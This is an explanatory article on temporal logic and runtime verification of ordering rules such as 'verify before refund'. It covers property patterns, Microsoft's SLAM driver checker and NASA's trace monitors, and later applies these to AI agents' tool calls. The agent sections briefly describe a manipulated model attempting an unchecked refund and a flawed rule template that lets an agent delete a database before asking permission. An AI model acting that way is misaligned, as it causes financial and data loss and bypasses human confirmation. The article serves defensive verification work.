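# Checking that one action comes before another: temporal safety properties and runtime verification, from classic software to AI agents

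## Ordering rules and the traces they are checked against

Many safety rules require one action to come before another. For example, a program must take a lock before it writes to shared data, and a customer-service system must verify a customer's identity before it pays out money. Computer scientists call such a requirement a temporal property, because whether a run of the system complies depends on the order of its actions. Since 1977 they have written temporal properties in formal logic, and they check them in two broad ways. One is to reason about everything a program could do, before it runs. The other is runtime verification, in which a tool checks the record of an actual run against the rule, during the run or afterwards. More recently, researchers have begun to apply such rules to AI agents, which are language models that act by calling tools in a loop.

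An event is one recorded step of a run, such as a function call or a command, together with its arguments. A trace is the sequence of events from one run, and a prefix is the part of a trace up to some point. The rules in the examples above are precedence rules, which allow action B only if check A has occurred earlier.

### One rule and four traces

Suppose a shop's customer service system can call `lookup` to fetch a customer's orders, `verify` to check that customers are who they claim to be, and `refund` to pay money back. Each function takes a customer's identifier, such as u1 or u2. The rule is that the system must verify the customer before paying a refund. Here are four traces.

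1. verify(u1), lookup(u1), refund(u1)
2. lookup(u1), refund(u1), verify(u1)
3. verify(u1), refund(u2)
4. verify(u1), lookup(u1)

Trace 1 is the ordinary good case. In trace 2 the payment comes before the check, and the late check does not undo it. In trace 3 the system verifies one customer and pays another. Trace 4 has a check and no payment, perhaps because the order did not qualify. Most people would accept traces 1 and 4 and reject traces 2 and 3. The obvious formal version of the rule classifies only three of the four correctly.

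### Writing the rule in temporal logic

The idea of using a logic of time for this purpose goes back to Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). Proof methods at the time dealt with programs that take an input, compute an output and stop. An operating system, by contrast, should run indefinitely, and it is correct if it keeps responding properly to requests, so its correctness depends on which events follow which. Leslie Lamport recalls in *The Temporal Logic of Actions* (1991) that Pnueli's logic had a single temporal operator, "forever", and that later logics added others such as "next", "until" and "since".

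Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the member of this family that matters here. An LTL formula is true or false at a given step of a trace, and a trace satisfies the formula if the formula is true at step 1. An event name such as `refund` is true at exactly those steps where a refund occurs. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or", and → "if … then". The temporal operators are these:

| Operator | True at a step when |
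|---|---|
| next p | p is true at the following step |
| eventually p | p is true at this step or some later one |
| always p | p is true at this step and every later one |
| p until q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that |
| p W q ("weak until") | p until q is true, or else p is true for ever |
| once p | p is true at this step or some earlier one |
| p since q | q is true now or earlier, and p has been true at every step after that |

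In trace 1, for example, `eventually refund` is true at step 1, and `once verify` is true at step 3. The last two operators refer to the past. Many textbooks leave them out of LTL, but they are convenient for precedence rules.

Looking forward from the start of the run, the refund rule reads "no refund until verify":

`¬refund W verify`

Looking back from each refund, it reads "always, if there is a refund, then there was once a verify":

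`always (refund → once verify)`

| Trace | Looking forward | Looking back | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | verify comes at step 1, so no refund precedes it | the refund at step 3 has a verify behind it | pass |
| 2 | the refund at step 2 comes before the verify at step 3 | the refund at step 2 has only a lookup behind it | fail |
| 3 | verify comes at step 1, so no refund precedes it | the refund at step 2 has a verify behind it | pass |
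| 4 | verify comes at step 1, so no refund precedes it | there is no refund to look back from | pass |

The two formulas agree on every possible trace because each is false exactly when some refund has no verify before it. *Events in Property Patterns*, by Chechik and Păun, defines a "precedes" operator that rules out this situation directly. In its notation, verify precedes refund when `¬(¬verify until refund)` is true, that is, when the trace never reaches a refund without a verify first. The choice of form is partly a matter of taste, but the backward form has the practical advantage that everything needed to evaluate it has already happened by the time of the refund.

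Trace 3 passes because the formulas contain event names but no arguments, so a verify event counts no matter which customer it was for. Requiring a verify for the same customer before each refund takes a parametric rule, and tools for such rules have to track each customer or object separately.

It is easy to write the ordinary "until" where the rule needs the weak one. A run containing only lookup(u1) is harmless, since no one received a refund, and it satisfies `¬refund W verify`. But it violates `¬refund until verify`, because the ordinary "until" requires a verify to occur eventually. None of the four traces would expose this mistake, since they all contain a verify.

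### Safety and liveness

A run can fail a rule by doing something wrong or by never doing something it should. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) introduced the terms safety property, which states that something will not happen, and liveness property, which states that something must happen. His examples were that a program started on correct input never stops with a wrong output (safety) and that it eventually stops (liveness). Lamport has since called these definitions informal.

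Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, used prefixes to define safety and liveness rigorously. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and extend a finished run by repeating its last state forever. The natural equivalent for a log of events is to add endless steps in which nothing happens. A property P is the set of acceptable executions. Here σ is an execution, σᵢ is its first i steps, α is any finite prefix, and β is any infinite continuation.

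- P is a safety property if, whenever σ is not in P, there is some i such that σᵢβ is not in P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is some β such that αβ is in P.

If a trace violates a safety property, it has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy the property. For a liveness property, every finite prefix can be extended to a trace that satisfies it.

The refund rule is a safety property because every trace that violates it has a finite prefix that already breaks the rule, whatever happens later. In trace 2, that prefix is lookup(u1), refund(u1). No verify comes before the refund, and the verify at step 3 cannot change that. In any violating trace, the prefix ends with the first unchecked refund.

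The rule "every refund is eventually recorded", or `always (refund → eventually record)`, is a liveness property, because every finite prefix of a run can still continue in a way that satisfies it. A run that has paid ten refunds and recorded none of them has not yet violated the rule, since the records could still follow. Alpern and Schneider call rules of this shape, in which B must occur after every A, "leads-to" properties. They are also called response rules. An observer can report a violation only after the run has ended with a record still missing. Adding a deadline makes the rule a safety property. "Every refund is recorded within one minute" is violated at an identifiable moment, when the minute passes without a record.

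Pnueli classified properties by writing them with explicit time variables and counting how many each one needed. "Every refund is eventually recorded" needs two, since for every time t₁ at which a refund occurs, there must be a time t₂ ≥ t₁ at which a record occurs. The refund rule also needs two, since for every time t₁ at which a refund occurs, there must be a time t₂ ≤ t₁ at which a verify occurs. Apart from the event names, the two differ only in the direction of the inequality, but this makes the first a liveness property and the second a safety property. When a refund happens, it is already settled whether a verify came before it, but a record could still come later.

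Some properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider give the ordinary "until" as an example, and it explains the problem with the single-lookup run above. `¬refund until verify` combines a safety property, that no refund comes before a verify, with a liveness property, that a verify eventually comes. The weak form keeps only the safety property, which is all the refund rule needs. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of one safety property and one liveness property.

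### The precedence pattern and its scopes

Formulas for more demanding rules quickly become hard to read. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999) open *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* with the requirement that, between being called to a floor and opening its doors there, a lift may arrive at that floor at most twice. In LTL this takes five nested "until" operators. They doubted that ordinary developers would learn to write such formulas reliably, so they offered a catalogue of ready-made patterns. A developer picks the pattern that fits the requirement, copies its formula and fills in the event names.

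Precedence is one of the patterns. Its global formula in the group's online catalogue, Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, is the forward-looking formula above with letters in place of the event names. The 1999 version is slightly stricter because it does not let the check and the action happen in the same step, but this makes no difference for a trace with one event per step.

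The catalogue also has a response pattern, which is easy to confuse with precedence. *Precedence Property Pattern*, the catalogue's page on precedence, describes the two as roughly converses, since precedence requires some cause before each effect and response requires some effect after each cause. Suppose a developer writes the refund rule as `always (verify → eventually refund)`. Trace 4 fails because the system checked a customer and then paid no refund. The formula requires a refund for everyone who passes the check. It also holds on the trace refund(u1), verify(u1), refund(u1), in which the first refund came before any check.

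Each pattern comes with a choice of scope, meaning the stretch of the run over which it applies. Suppose that the customer-service system also records when a support session opens and closes. The five scopes then give five versions of the refund rule:

| Scope | Where the rule applies |
|---|---|
| Global | the whole run |
| Before close | the run up to the first close |
| After open | everything after an open |
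| Between open and close | each stretch from an open to the close that ends it |
| After open until close | the same, but also a last stretch that no close ever ends |

Scopes are useful because, under a global rule, an earlier action counts for the rest of the trace. A verify in Monday's session permits a refund in Friday's if both are in the same trace. With a session scope, the system has to verify again before Friday's refund.

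The last two rows look nearly identical, and the difference between them is worth working through. Their formulas, a little simplified for traces with one event per step, are:

`always ((open ∧ eventually close) → (¬refund until (verify ∨ close)))`

`always (open → (¬refund W (verify ∨ close)))`

If a run opens a session, pays a refund without a check and then crashes, the "between" formula is true because the session never closes, so the run passes. The "after … until" formula becomes false at the refund. Both are safety properties, but "between" is violated only when the session closes, which is too late to stop the refund.

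A ready-made formula can miss a violation. The catalogue's entry for "after open" is `always ¬open ∨ eventually (open ∧ (¬refund W verify))`. On the trace open, refund(u1), open, verify(u1), the formula is true because `¬refund W verify` holds from the second open onwards, even though the refund followed the first open with no check in between. The formula is safe if a run can contain only one open. Otherwise, a developer should probably choose another.

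### What people wrote in practice

To test whether a handful of patterns would be enough, Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources. The specifications came from published papers, researchers who answered their requests, and student projects in a graduate course, and covered systems ranging from hardware protocols to avionics and databases. Dwyer's team sorted them by hand, and 511 (92%) matched a pattern.

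That figure is a little high because it includes 49 response rules of two kinds that the researchers first met during the survey and then added to the catalogue as variants. Without those rules, the share would be about 83%. Also, 304 of the 555 specifications came from the researchers, their collaborators and their students. This seems to matter less than one might fear, since the same three patterns were the most common both in that group and in the rest, and the researchers' own circle wrote more of the specifications that fitted no pattern. Having the catalogue did change what the circle wrote, however. Only 5% of their specifications from before the catalogue used a scope other than the whole run, compared with 33% of their later ones.

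Response was by far the most common pattern, with 245 specifications, followed by rules that something is always true (119) and rules that something never happens (85). Precedence had 26, and all but one of those applied to the whole run. These counts reflect the concerns of people who verified concurrent systems in the 1990s, mostly whether requests get answers. They are not evidence that check-before-action rules are rare in software that handles money or permissions.

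About 10 of the specifications, or around 2%, were clearly wrong, because the formula either did not match its written description or made no sense. This is surely a lower bound, since some specifications had no description, and a plausible but wrong formula cannot be detected without one. Many of these formulas had also appeared in published papers, so they were presumably written with some care.

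### A fresh check for every refund

One mistake is especially easy to make with a precedence rule, because the formula matches the English sentence so well. Consider this trace:

verify(u1), refund(u1), refund(u1), refund(u1)

It satisfies `¬refund W verify`. The formula places no restriction on the run after the first verify, so a single check allows any number of refunds. Dwyer and colleagues point out that the pattern does not guarantee a one-to-one correspondence between checks and actions, and *Precedence Property Pattern* includes a similar note. This is fine for some rules, such as requiring a user to log in once before reading many files, but the shop may well want a new check for each refund.

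The catalogue has no ready-made formula for that, but the operators above are enough to build one:

`(¬refund W verify) ∧ always (refund → next (¬refund W verify))`

The first part is the old rule. The second part restarts that rule after every refund, so from the next step on, no refund is allowed until another verify. On the trace with three refunds, the first refund passes and the second fails. The verdicts on the four original traces don't change, including the unwanted pass for trace 3. The new rule is still a safety property, because each violation happens at a particular refund.

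Without the "next", the second part would be `always (refund → (¬refund W verify))`, which is false of any run that contains a refund. The weak until fails at the step of the refund, because `refund` is true there and `verify` is not.

Chechik and Păun warn, however, that the truth of formulas with "next" may change when a system merely stays in the same state for an extra step. A duplicated line in a log is the equivalent of that extra step. If the logging software writes one refund twice, the verdict under the plain precedence rule stays the same, but the second entry violates the fresh-check rule because it counts as another refund without its own check. This would be a false alarm, a reported violation that on inspection is not a fault.

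The fresh-check rule fails at the second refund on the trace verify(u1), verify(u1), refund(u1), refund(u1), because it allows only one refund before the next verify. "One check each" could also reasonably mean that checks accumulate, so that two checks cover two refunds. Lamport's 1977 paper has an example of this kind, in which a producer puts messages into a buffer and a consumer takes them out. The consumer must never take a message that the producer has not yet produced. Lamport counted the messages in the buffer, n, and proved that n always stays between 0 and the buffer's capacity b by showing that this is true at the start and that no step of either process can make it false. An LTL formula can express such a count for any fixed b, though the formula gets longer as b grows. If there is no upper limit on how many checks may accumulate, no LTL formula can express the rule, and a checker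 needs a counter.

### When the trace comes from an AI agent

For an AI agent, the natural events are its tool calls, which are requests to run a named function with given arguments. `refund(u1)` could be a line in an agent's log or an ordinary program's. A full agent log usually also includes what each tool returned, what the user wrote, and the text the model produced between calls.

Someone therefore has to decide which trace entries count as which event, a step known as labelling. If the labels are wrong, a correct formula can still give the wrong result. Suppose the agent calls `verify(u1)`, the tool reports that the identity does not match, and the agent pays the refund anyway. If every call to `verify` counts as a verify event, this trace passes, so the developer should count only the calls that returned a match. Free text is harder to label, because an agent that writes "I have confirmed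 your identity" may not have done so.

An agent given the same request can also produce trace 1 one day and trace 2 the next. The field has dealt with this kind of variation from the beginning. Lamport was writing about programs in which several processes run at once and can interleave their steps in so many ways that he considered exhaustive testing impossible. His formal model even allows a single assignment to pick any one of several values. Pnueli's systems are also nondeterministic, meaning that one state can have several possible successors. He remarked that his definition covers robot-driving programs and even biological systems, provided that they change in discrete steps.

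Whether a formula is true of a trace depends only on the events in the trace. In trace 2, no verify comes before the refund, whether the trace came from a C program, a human clerk or a language model. The kind of system matters when one wants to draw conclusions about the system from its traces. For Alpern and Schneider, a program has a property if all of its executions do. Lamport could establish this from the program's flowchart. Nobody has a comparable flowchart for a language model, so a tester who reads an agent's traces learns about those runs, and needs many repeated runs to learn anything more general.

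## Lock rules in Windows device drivers: checking every execution before the program runs

The text of an ordinary program determines every run it could have, so a tester does not have to rely on traces. A tool can check an ordering rule against every possible run before the program is executed. Microsoft began doing this with Windows device drivers in the early 2000s.

A device driver is software that connects hardware, such as a printer or a network card, to the operating system. Most Windows drivers run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a faulty driver can crash the whole machine. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) reports that driver bugs caused 85% of system crashes in Windows XP. One reason was that programmers had to master complex rules for how a driver may call the kernel's functions.

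A typical rule concerns the spinlock, which protects data that several processors share. A driver must acquire the lock before releasing it, and must never do either twice in a row. A driver that tries to acquire a spinlock it already holds will wait for itself forever. Ball and Rajamani (2001), in *Automatically Validating Temporal Safety Properties of Interfaces*, presented SLAM, a toolkit that checks such rules in C code, and applied it to locking in Windows NT drivers. SLAM later became the engine of Static Driver Verifier, a tool that Microsoft ships to driver developers.

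### The rule as a state machine

The underlying idea, that the operations permitted on an object depend on what has already happened to it, is older than SLAM. Strom and Yemini named it "typestate" in 1986. A variable's type tells the compiler that it holds a file, for example, and its typestate adds whether the file is open at this point in the program. A lock has two such states:

| State | On acquire | On release |
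|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | go to Locked | error |
| Locked | error | go to Unlocked |

The lock rule is a little like the fresh-check rule for refunds, since each acquire permits exactly one release. A run that acquires the lock and never releases it passes, because none of its calls leads to an error. To catch that fault, a rule writer could treat the end of the driver routine as a third event and make that event an error in the Locked state.

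SLAM's users write these machines in a small C-like language. A rule declares a variable for the current state and gives a few lines of code to run at each relevant call. SLAM inserts those lines into the driver, together with a single error state. The driver can break the rule if and only if some run of the combined program reaches the error state, so SLAM can check the order of calls by checking whether that state is reachable.

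### A ten-line driver

*A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (Ball, Levin and Rajamani, 2011) illustrates the method with a fragment in which the same condition guards both the acquire and the release. The routine below has the same structure. It sends a packet to a device and takes the lock only if the device has more than one user. The lock starts unlocked.

```
1   void send(int users) {
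2       int size = length(packet);
3       if (users > 1)
4           acquire(lock);
5       copy(packet, device, size);
6       sent = sent + size;
7       packet = next(packet);
8       if (users > 1)
9           release(lock);
10  }
```

The routine is correct, because lines 3 and 8 test the same thing and nothing in between changes `users`. A tool has to work this out, but it can't try every input, because `users` alone has about four billion possible values on most machines.

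SLAM first replaces the driver with a Boolean program, which keeps the branches, loops and function calls but has only true/false variables. In the first attempt the only variable is `locked`, which comes from the rule. SLAM drops all other data, and wherever a branch depended on that data, it allows both outcomes. These are marked `?` here:

```
        locked = false;
3       if (?)
4           { if (locked) error;  locked = true; }
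8       if (?)
9           { if (!locked) error;  locked = false; }
```

Every run of the driver is also a run of the Boolean program, so if the Boolean program cannot reach the error, neither can the driver. The Boolean program also has extra runs that the driver could never produce.

SLAM then searches the Boolean program exhaustively. This is possible because true/false variables have only finitely many combinations of values, and SLAM summarises the effect of each function so that recursive calls do not make the search endless. In the example, two free choices give four paths. Three are harmless, but the fourth skips line 4 and executes line 9, which releases a lock the driver never acquired.

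SLAM then checks whether the real driver could follow this path. It collects the conditions that must hold along the path and passes them to an automated theorem prover. Skipping line 4 requires `¬(users > 1)`, and executing line 9 requires `users > 1`. No value of `users` satisfies both, so the path exists only in the simplified program.

The contradiction also shows which fact was missing. SLAM adds a true/false variable for `users > 1`, here called `many`, and builds the Boolean program again:

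```
        locked = false;  many = ?;
3       if (many)
4           { if (locked) error;  locked = true; }
8       if (many)
9           { if (!locked) error;  locked = false; }
```

Only two paths remain. The driver either acquires the lock and then releases it, or does neither. The search finds no error, which proves that the routine obeys the rule for every value of `users` and every packet.

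Suppose a programmer replaces line 7 with `users = count_users();`, and another process can open the device while the packet is being copied. In the Boolean program, line 7 becomes `many = ?`, and the search again finds a path that skips line 4 and executes line 9. This time the conditions are `¬(users₀ > 1)` and `users₁ > 1`, where `users₀` and `users₁` are the values before and after line 7. Both conditions hold when `users₀` is 1 and `users₁` is 2, so SLAM reports the path as a fault. An ordinary test would expose the fault only if the number of users rose during the call.

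Each refinement rules out the path that prompted it, but there may always be another, so the process may never end. Still, Ball, Levin and Rajamani report that the method gave a definite answer over 96% of the time on large classes of drivers. *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004) explains that drivers suit the method because they are relatively small, usually under 100,000 lines, and most of the rules depend on which branches the code takes and very little on data. A few facts like `users > 1` are often enough to check a rule.

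### Faults and false alarms

A driver is not a complete program, because Windows calls its routines and those routines call kernel functions. Static Driver Verifier therefore includes a hand-written model of the driver's surroundings, in which a simplified stand-in, or stub, replaces each kernel function. Many stubs return any value that the real function might return.

This can cause false alarms. If `count_users` were a kernel function whose answer never changed during a call, its stub might still return 1 and then 2, and the fault above would not be real. It is more serious if a stub leaves out something the real function can do, because the tool may then pass a faulty driver. A driver is therefore "proved" to follow a rule only under this model of Windows.

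Ball, Levin and Rajamani give results for several versions of the tool. The first found about one real bug per driver in 30 sample drivers that Microsoft supplied to other companies. These drivers were already well tested, and the bugs mattered because developers often copied the sample code. During the development of Windows 7, Microsoft ran version 2.0 late in the cycle, after all its other tools, and found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. Accuracy depended on which of two interfaces the driver used:

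| Interface | Reported faults that were real | Checks that gave no result |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Driver Model (older) | 90% | 3.5% |
| Windows Driver Framework (newer) | 98% | 0.04% |

The difference probably arose partly because the designers of the newer interface wrote the rules while they were designing it. If a rule was awkward to express, they tried to change the interface.

The running time was also acceptable. Checking 100 drivers against 80 rules took 8,000 runs over 450,000 lines of code, and about 30 hours on an eight-core machine. The team stopped any run that reached 20 minutes, and over 97% of the runs either passed the driver or reported a bug.

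Writing the rules was harder at first, and one senior manager remarked that it took a Ph.D. The team tested early rules on drivers with deliberately inserted bugs, then discussed the results on real drivers with the drivers' owners. By version 2.0, software engineers and interns with no background in formal verification had written or revised about 150 of the more than 210 rules.

These figures come from the tool's developers, who do not estimate how many faults it missed and say they have no reliable data on drivers written outside Microsoft. They also report that SLAM could not handle programs with hundreds of thousands of lines, treated each program as sequential, and in practice could not prove rules that depended on complicated data structures in memory.

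### Why the method does not carry over to a language model

Microsoft also had a tool called Driver Verifier, which looks for faults while a driver runs. Like any monitor, it can only check paths that a user or a test triggers. Static Driver Verifier checks all paths, including those nobody has run, such as the one in which a second user arrives between lines 3 and 8.

The checker works only on code whose behaviour it can simplify. A language model's code is mostly arithmetic on billions of learned numbers, and the operations are much the same whether the output is a lookup or a refund. Nobody knows of a short list of facts, comparable to `users > 1`, that determines which tool call the model will output. A simplified version of the model would be as hard to analyse as the original if it kept all the numbers, and would have to allow every output if it dropped them.

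Allowing every output is useful, however. *AgentVerify* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, proposes to model only the ordinary code that passes text to the language model and runs the tools it requests. This code becomes a finite state machine, with the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle" inside it. In SLAM's terms, the language model is a stub that may return any call.

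### The refund rule with an unrestricted model

Suppose the shop's agent serves one customer at a time, and the surrounding code keeps a flag:

```
1   verified = false
2   repeat:
3       call = any of lookup, verify, refund
4       if call is refund and not verified: refuse it
5       otherwise: run the call
6       if the call was verify and the identity matched: verified = true
```

Line 3 is where the language model would be. The search has only two states to consider, and each of them has four possible continuations:

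| verified | lookup | verify, no match | verify, match | refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | stays false | stays false | becomes true | refused, stays false |
| true | stays true | stays true | stays true | paid, stays true |

The code pays refunds only when the flag is true, and only a successful verify makes it true. This proves `always (refund → once verify)` for runs of any length, if "refund" means a refund that the code carried out and "verify" means a check that found a match. The proof assumes nothing about the language model, so it still holds if a malicious customer manipulates the model or the shop replaces it.

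If the programmer deletes line 4 and runs every call, the search returns a path with a single event, refund(u1). It would return this path for any model, even one that had verified the customer first in a million consecutive runs. For a driver, SLAM would next check whether the program could actually follow the path. Doing the same for a language model would require finding an input that makes it request a refund before verifying the customer, or proving that no such input exists. A tester may find one by running the agent, but failing to find one doesn't prove that there is none. Refinement is therefore unavailable in practice, and this approach can only prove rules that the surrounding code enforces on its own.

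For six lines of code, the proof is arguably redundant, because line 4 already blocks the bad call at run time. In a larger system, the blocking code can have faults of its own, and the search is good at finding these. Suppose the agent can serve both u1 and u2 in one run, and the rule requires a check on the same customer. The search then returns verify(u1), refund(u2), because the flag does not record whose identity matched. The programmer can fix this by storing the identifiers that matched and looking for the refund's customer among them. A search could also reveal a second tool that pays out money without passing line 4, but not if someone left that tool out of line 3, which is the same mistake as writing an incomplete stub.

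### How much evidence there is

The experiments in *AgentVerify* do not test this argument. The preprint defines its problem as checking all possible traces of an agent, but the experiments only check recorded ones, from 15 synthetic scenarios run with GPT-4-turbo. Its trace checker scored 86.67%, compared with 80.00% for simple conditions checked before and after each action. That gap equals one scenario out of 15 and is not statistically significant (p = 0.43). The trace checker's score was also the same in all three repetitions, which is surprising because the agent was supposed to generate new traces each time at different randomness settings.

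One of the preprint's 23 rule templates also has an ordering problem. It is meant to ensure that a human confirms critical actions, but it requires the confirmation within k steps after the action. Read literally, it lets an agent delete a database and then ask for permission. The template is a response rule with a deadline, and it would protect the database only if "critical action" referred to the agent's request to delete it and the code waited for the human's answer before deleting anything.

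Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and put *AgentVerify* among the 12 with a high risk of bias. Fifteen of the studies cover methods that check before execution, but most of these methods need a finite workflow fixed in advance. AgentProof, for example, extracts a graph of an agent's possible steps from four common development frameworks. If the graph passes, no run that follows it can break the rules checked. Of 18 workflows, 55% failed a policy requiring a human gate, and checking took less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on AgentProof as very low because it comes from one small study.

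Dantas and colleagues also conclude that static checking is "structurally inapplicable" to agents that make up their plans as they go, which they believe describes most agents in use. This seems right about the plan, which does not exist before the run, but too strong about the code that every call has to pass through. In the refund example, the six lines around the agent can still be proved correct however the agent plans. The review describes a system that takes a similar approach, Google's VeriGuard, which verifies a policy in advance and then uses it to filter the agent's actions during the run. They consider it the closest that any of the studies comes to covering whole runs of agents that plan freely, although someone still has to specify a finite policy beforehand.

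## NASA's rover software: turning a formula into a monitor

While Microsoft was building SLAM to check every possible run of a program in advance, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center were checking only the runs a program actually makes. In *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, Havelund and Roşu (2002) argued that exhaustive checkers scale poorly, whereas testing scales well and most engineers already do it. They believed engineers would accept lower coverage in return for a fast, fully automatic tool. Their tool, PathExplorer, turns a temporal formula into a monitor, a program that reads a trace event by event and reports whether the trace violates the formula.

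### One bit instead of the whole trace

Take the backward-looking refund rule, `always (refund → once verify)`. A simple checker could search back through the log at every refund, but the search would take longer as the log grew. Havelund and Roşu's monitors don't need the log, because the value of a past-time operator depends only on the current event and on values from one step earlier. `once verify` is true now if the current event is a verify, or if `once verify` was true a step ago. For this rule, the monitor therefore has to remember a single bit:

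```
once_verify = false
for each event:
    once_verify = (event is verify) or once_verify
    if event is refund and not once_verify: report a violation
```

Here is the calculation for traces 1 and 2, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

| Trace | Event | `verify` | `once verify`, a step ago | `once verify`, now | `refund` | `refund → once verify` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | verify(u1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
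| 1 | lookup(u1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | refund(u1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | lookup(u1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | refund(u1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** |
| 2 | verify(u1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In trace 2, the monitor reports the violation at the refund. The last column returns to 1 at the late verify, so the monitor has to either report the violation when it happens or store it in another bit.

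The same method works for any formula made of past-time operators. PathExplorer lists the subformulas, which are all the parts of the formula that are themselves true or false at a step. Without its "always", the refund rule has four: `verify`, `once verify`, `refund` and the whole implication. The monitor keeps an old bit and a new bit for each. At every event it calculates the new bits, starting with the smallest parts:

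| Subformula | New bit |
|---|---|
| an event name | 1 if the current event has that name |
| ¬A, A ∧ B, A ∨ B, A → B | calculated from the new bits of A and B |
| previously A | the old bit of A |
| once A | new bit of A, or old bit of `once A` |
| A since B | new bit of B, or both the new bit of A and the old bit of `A since B` |

If the new bit for the whole formula is 0, the monitor reports a violation. After this check, it copies the new bits over the old ones and waits for the next event. The "always" at the front needs no bit, because the monitor repeats the test at every step.

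The monitor for a formula with k subformulas stores 2k bits and does work proportional to k for each event. For the refund rule, that is eight bits, however long the run is. Havelund and Roşu also point out that the monitor never reads most of the old bits again. One bit per temporal operator is enough, which is why the short program above needs only one.

The line for "since" handles rules where a check can expire. `always (refund → (¬close since verify))` allows a refund only if a verify has occurred and no session has closed since. On the trace verify(u1), refund(u1), close, refund(u1), the bit for `¬close since verify` takes the values 1, 1, 0, 0, so the first refund passes and the second fails.

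Havelund and Roşu wanted to be able to attach a monitor to a program that was already running, and they assumed that nothing had changed before that point. Their pseudocode uses the first event only to set the old bits and starts testing at the second, so it would miss an unchecked refund if it were the first event. The short program above starts from an empty past and catches it. But either version could raise a false alarm at the refund if the customer passed the check before the monitor started.

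*On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (2012) proves that the safety properties are exactly those of the form "always P", where P is a condition on the events so far. A monitor for any safety property therefore only has to look backwards, although checking P may take more than a fixed number of bits of memory, as it does for the rule that lets checks accumulate without limit.

### Getting events out of the program

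A monitor depends on instrumentation, extra code that makes the program report its events. In the shop's system, this could be a line inside `refund` that sends "refund u1" each time the function runs. Java PathExplorer, the version for Java programs, inserts such code automatically. The user lists the variables and conditions of interest, and the tool changes the compiled program to report whenever a condition becomes true or false.

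The events then travel as plain text to the monitors, which can run on a different computer from the program and be written in a different language. Havelund and Roşu also describe inline monitoring, which places the monitor's code inside the program. This can slow the program down, but it shows exactly where in the execution an event occurred, and the monitor can raise an exception so the program can try to recover.

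Instrumentation determines what a monitor can detect. If the shop has a second function that pays out money and nobody instruments it, its payments produce no events, so the monitor can't flag them. If nobody instruments `verify`, every refund causes a false alarm. These omissions matter most when people add instrumentation by hand, as they did for the controller of NASA's experimental K9 rover. The tool in *Combining Test Case Generation and Runtime Verification* (Artho, Barringer and colleagues, 2005) instrumented Java automatically, but the controller was written in C++.

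### What a monitor can conclude in the middle of a run

The bits show whether a rule has held so far. During a live run it is also useful to know whether that can still change. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart defined three verdicts for a prefix:

- The rule is kept for good if every possible continuation satisfies it.
- It is broken for good if no continuation does.
- Otherwise it is undecided.

The table gives the verdicts for the plain refund rule, the fresh-check rule (a new verify for each refund) and the rule that every refund is eventually recorded:

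| Prefix | Plain refund rule | Fresh-check rule | Record rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| lookup(u1) | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| lookup(u1), refund(u1) | broken for good | broken for good | undecided |
| verify(u1) | kept for good | undecided | undecided |
| verify(u1), refund(u1), record(u1) | kept for good | undecided | undecided |

After a single verify, no later event can break the plain refund rule, so the monitor could stop there. The fresh-check rule is never permanently satisfied, because a refund without a fresh check may still follow.

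No prefix is enough to decide whether the record rule holds. It is a liveness property, so it can still be satisfied after any prefix, but a later refund that the system never records would violate it. Researchers call a rule monitorable if, after every prefix, some continuation would lead to a final verdict. The record rule is therefore not monitorable, but both refund rules are, because an unchecked refund would violate them.

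A monitor can still track what is outstanding. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart later introduced RV-LTL, a four-verdict version that splits "undecided" into "presumably kept" and "presumably broken", depending on whether the rule would count as kept or broken if the run stopped there. The record rule is presumably broken while a refund awaits its record and presumably kept otherwise. *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) builds RV-LTL monitors for rules that also compare numbers, such as amounts of money, from step to step. No algorithm can monitor every such rule, so the paper identifies classes of rules that can be monitored.

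Eagle, a later monitoring language from the NASA group and its collaborators, deals with outstanding duties by rewriting the formula as events arrive. Barringer, Goldberg and colleagues, in *EAGLE can do Efficient LTL Monitoring*, define the operators by equations, such as "eventually F means F now, or eventually F from the next step". After a refund, the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy is therefore:

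`eventually record ∧ always (refund → eventually record)`

A record removes the first part. Ten refunds in a row leave the same formula as one, because Eagle simplifies "A and A" to "A". One record then clears all ten, which is correct for this formula, although the shop's accountants probably want a record for each refund. The simplification also keeps the formula from growing with the trace. For an original formula of size m, Barringer and colleagues prove a limit proportional to m × 2^m. This is much larger than one bit per operator, but it covers formulas that mix past and future operators.

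Rewriting can be fast in practice. *Experiments with Test Case Generation and Runtime Analysis* (Artho, Drusinsky and colleagues, 2003) describes a similar method in Java PathExplorer. The method checked 100 million events in under three minutes against the rule that a green traffic light must not turn red until it has been yellow.

When the trace ends, Eagle treats any unresolved "eventually" as false and any unresolved "always" as true. A trace whose last refund has no record therefore fails the check. This is sensible if the run is over, but if someone cut the log at midnight, the record may be in the next file.

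A deadline removes the difficulty. Metric temporal logic, which Dr. Dobb's' *Runtime Monitoring & Software Verification* (2004) introduces to programmers, adds time limits to the operators of LTL. With a limit of 60 seconds, the record rule becomes:

`always (refund → eventually≤60s record)`

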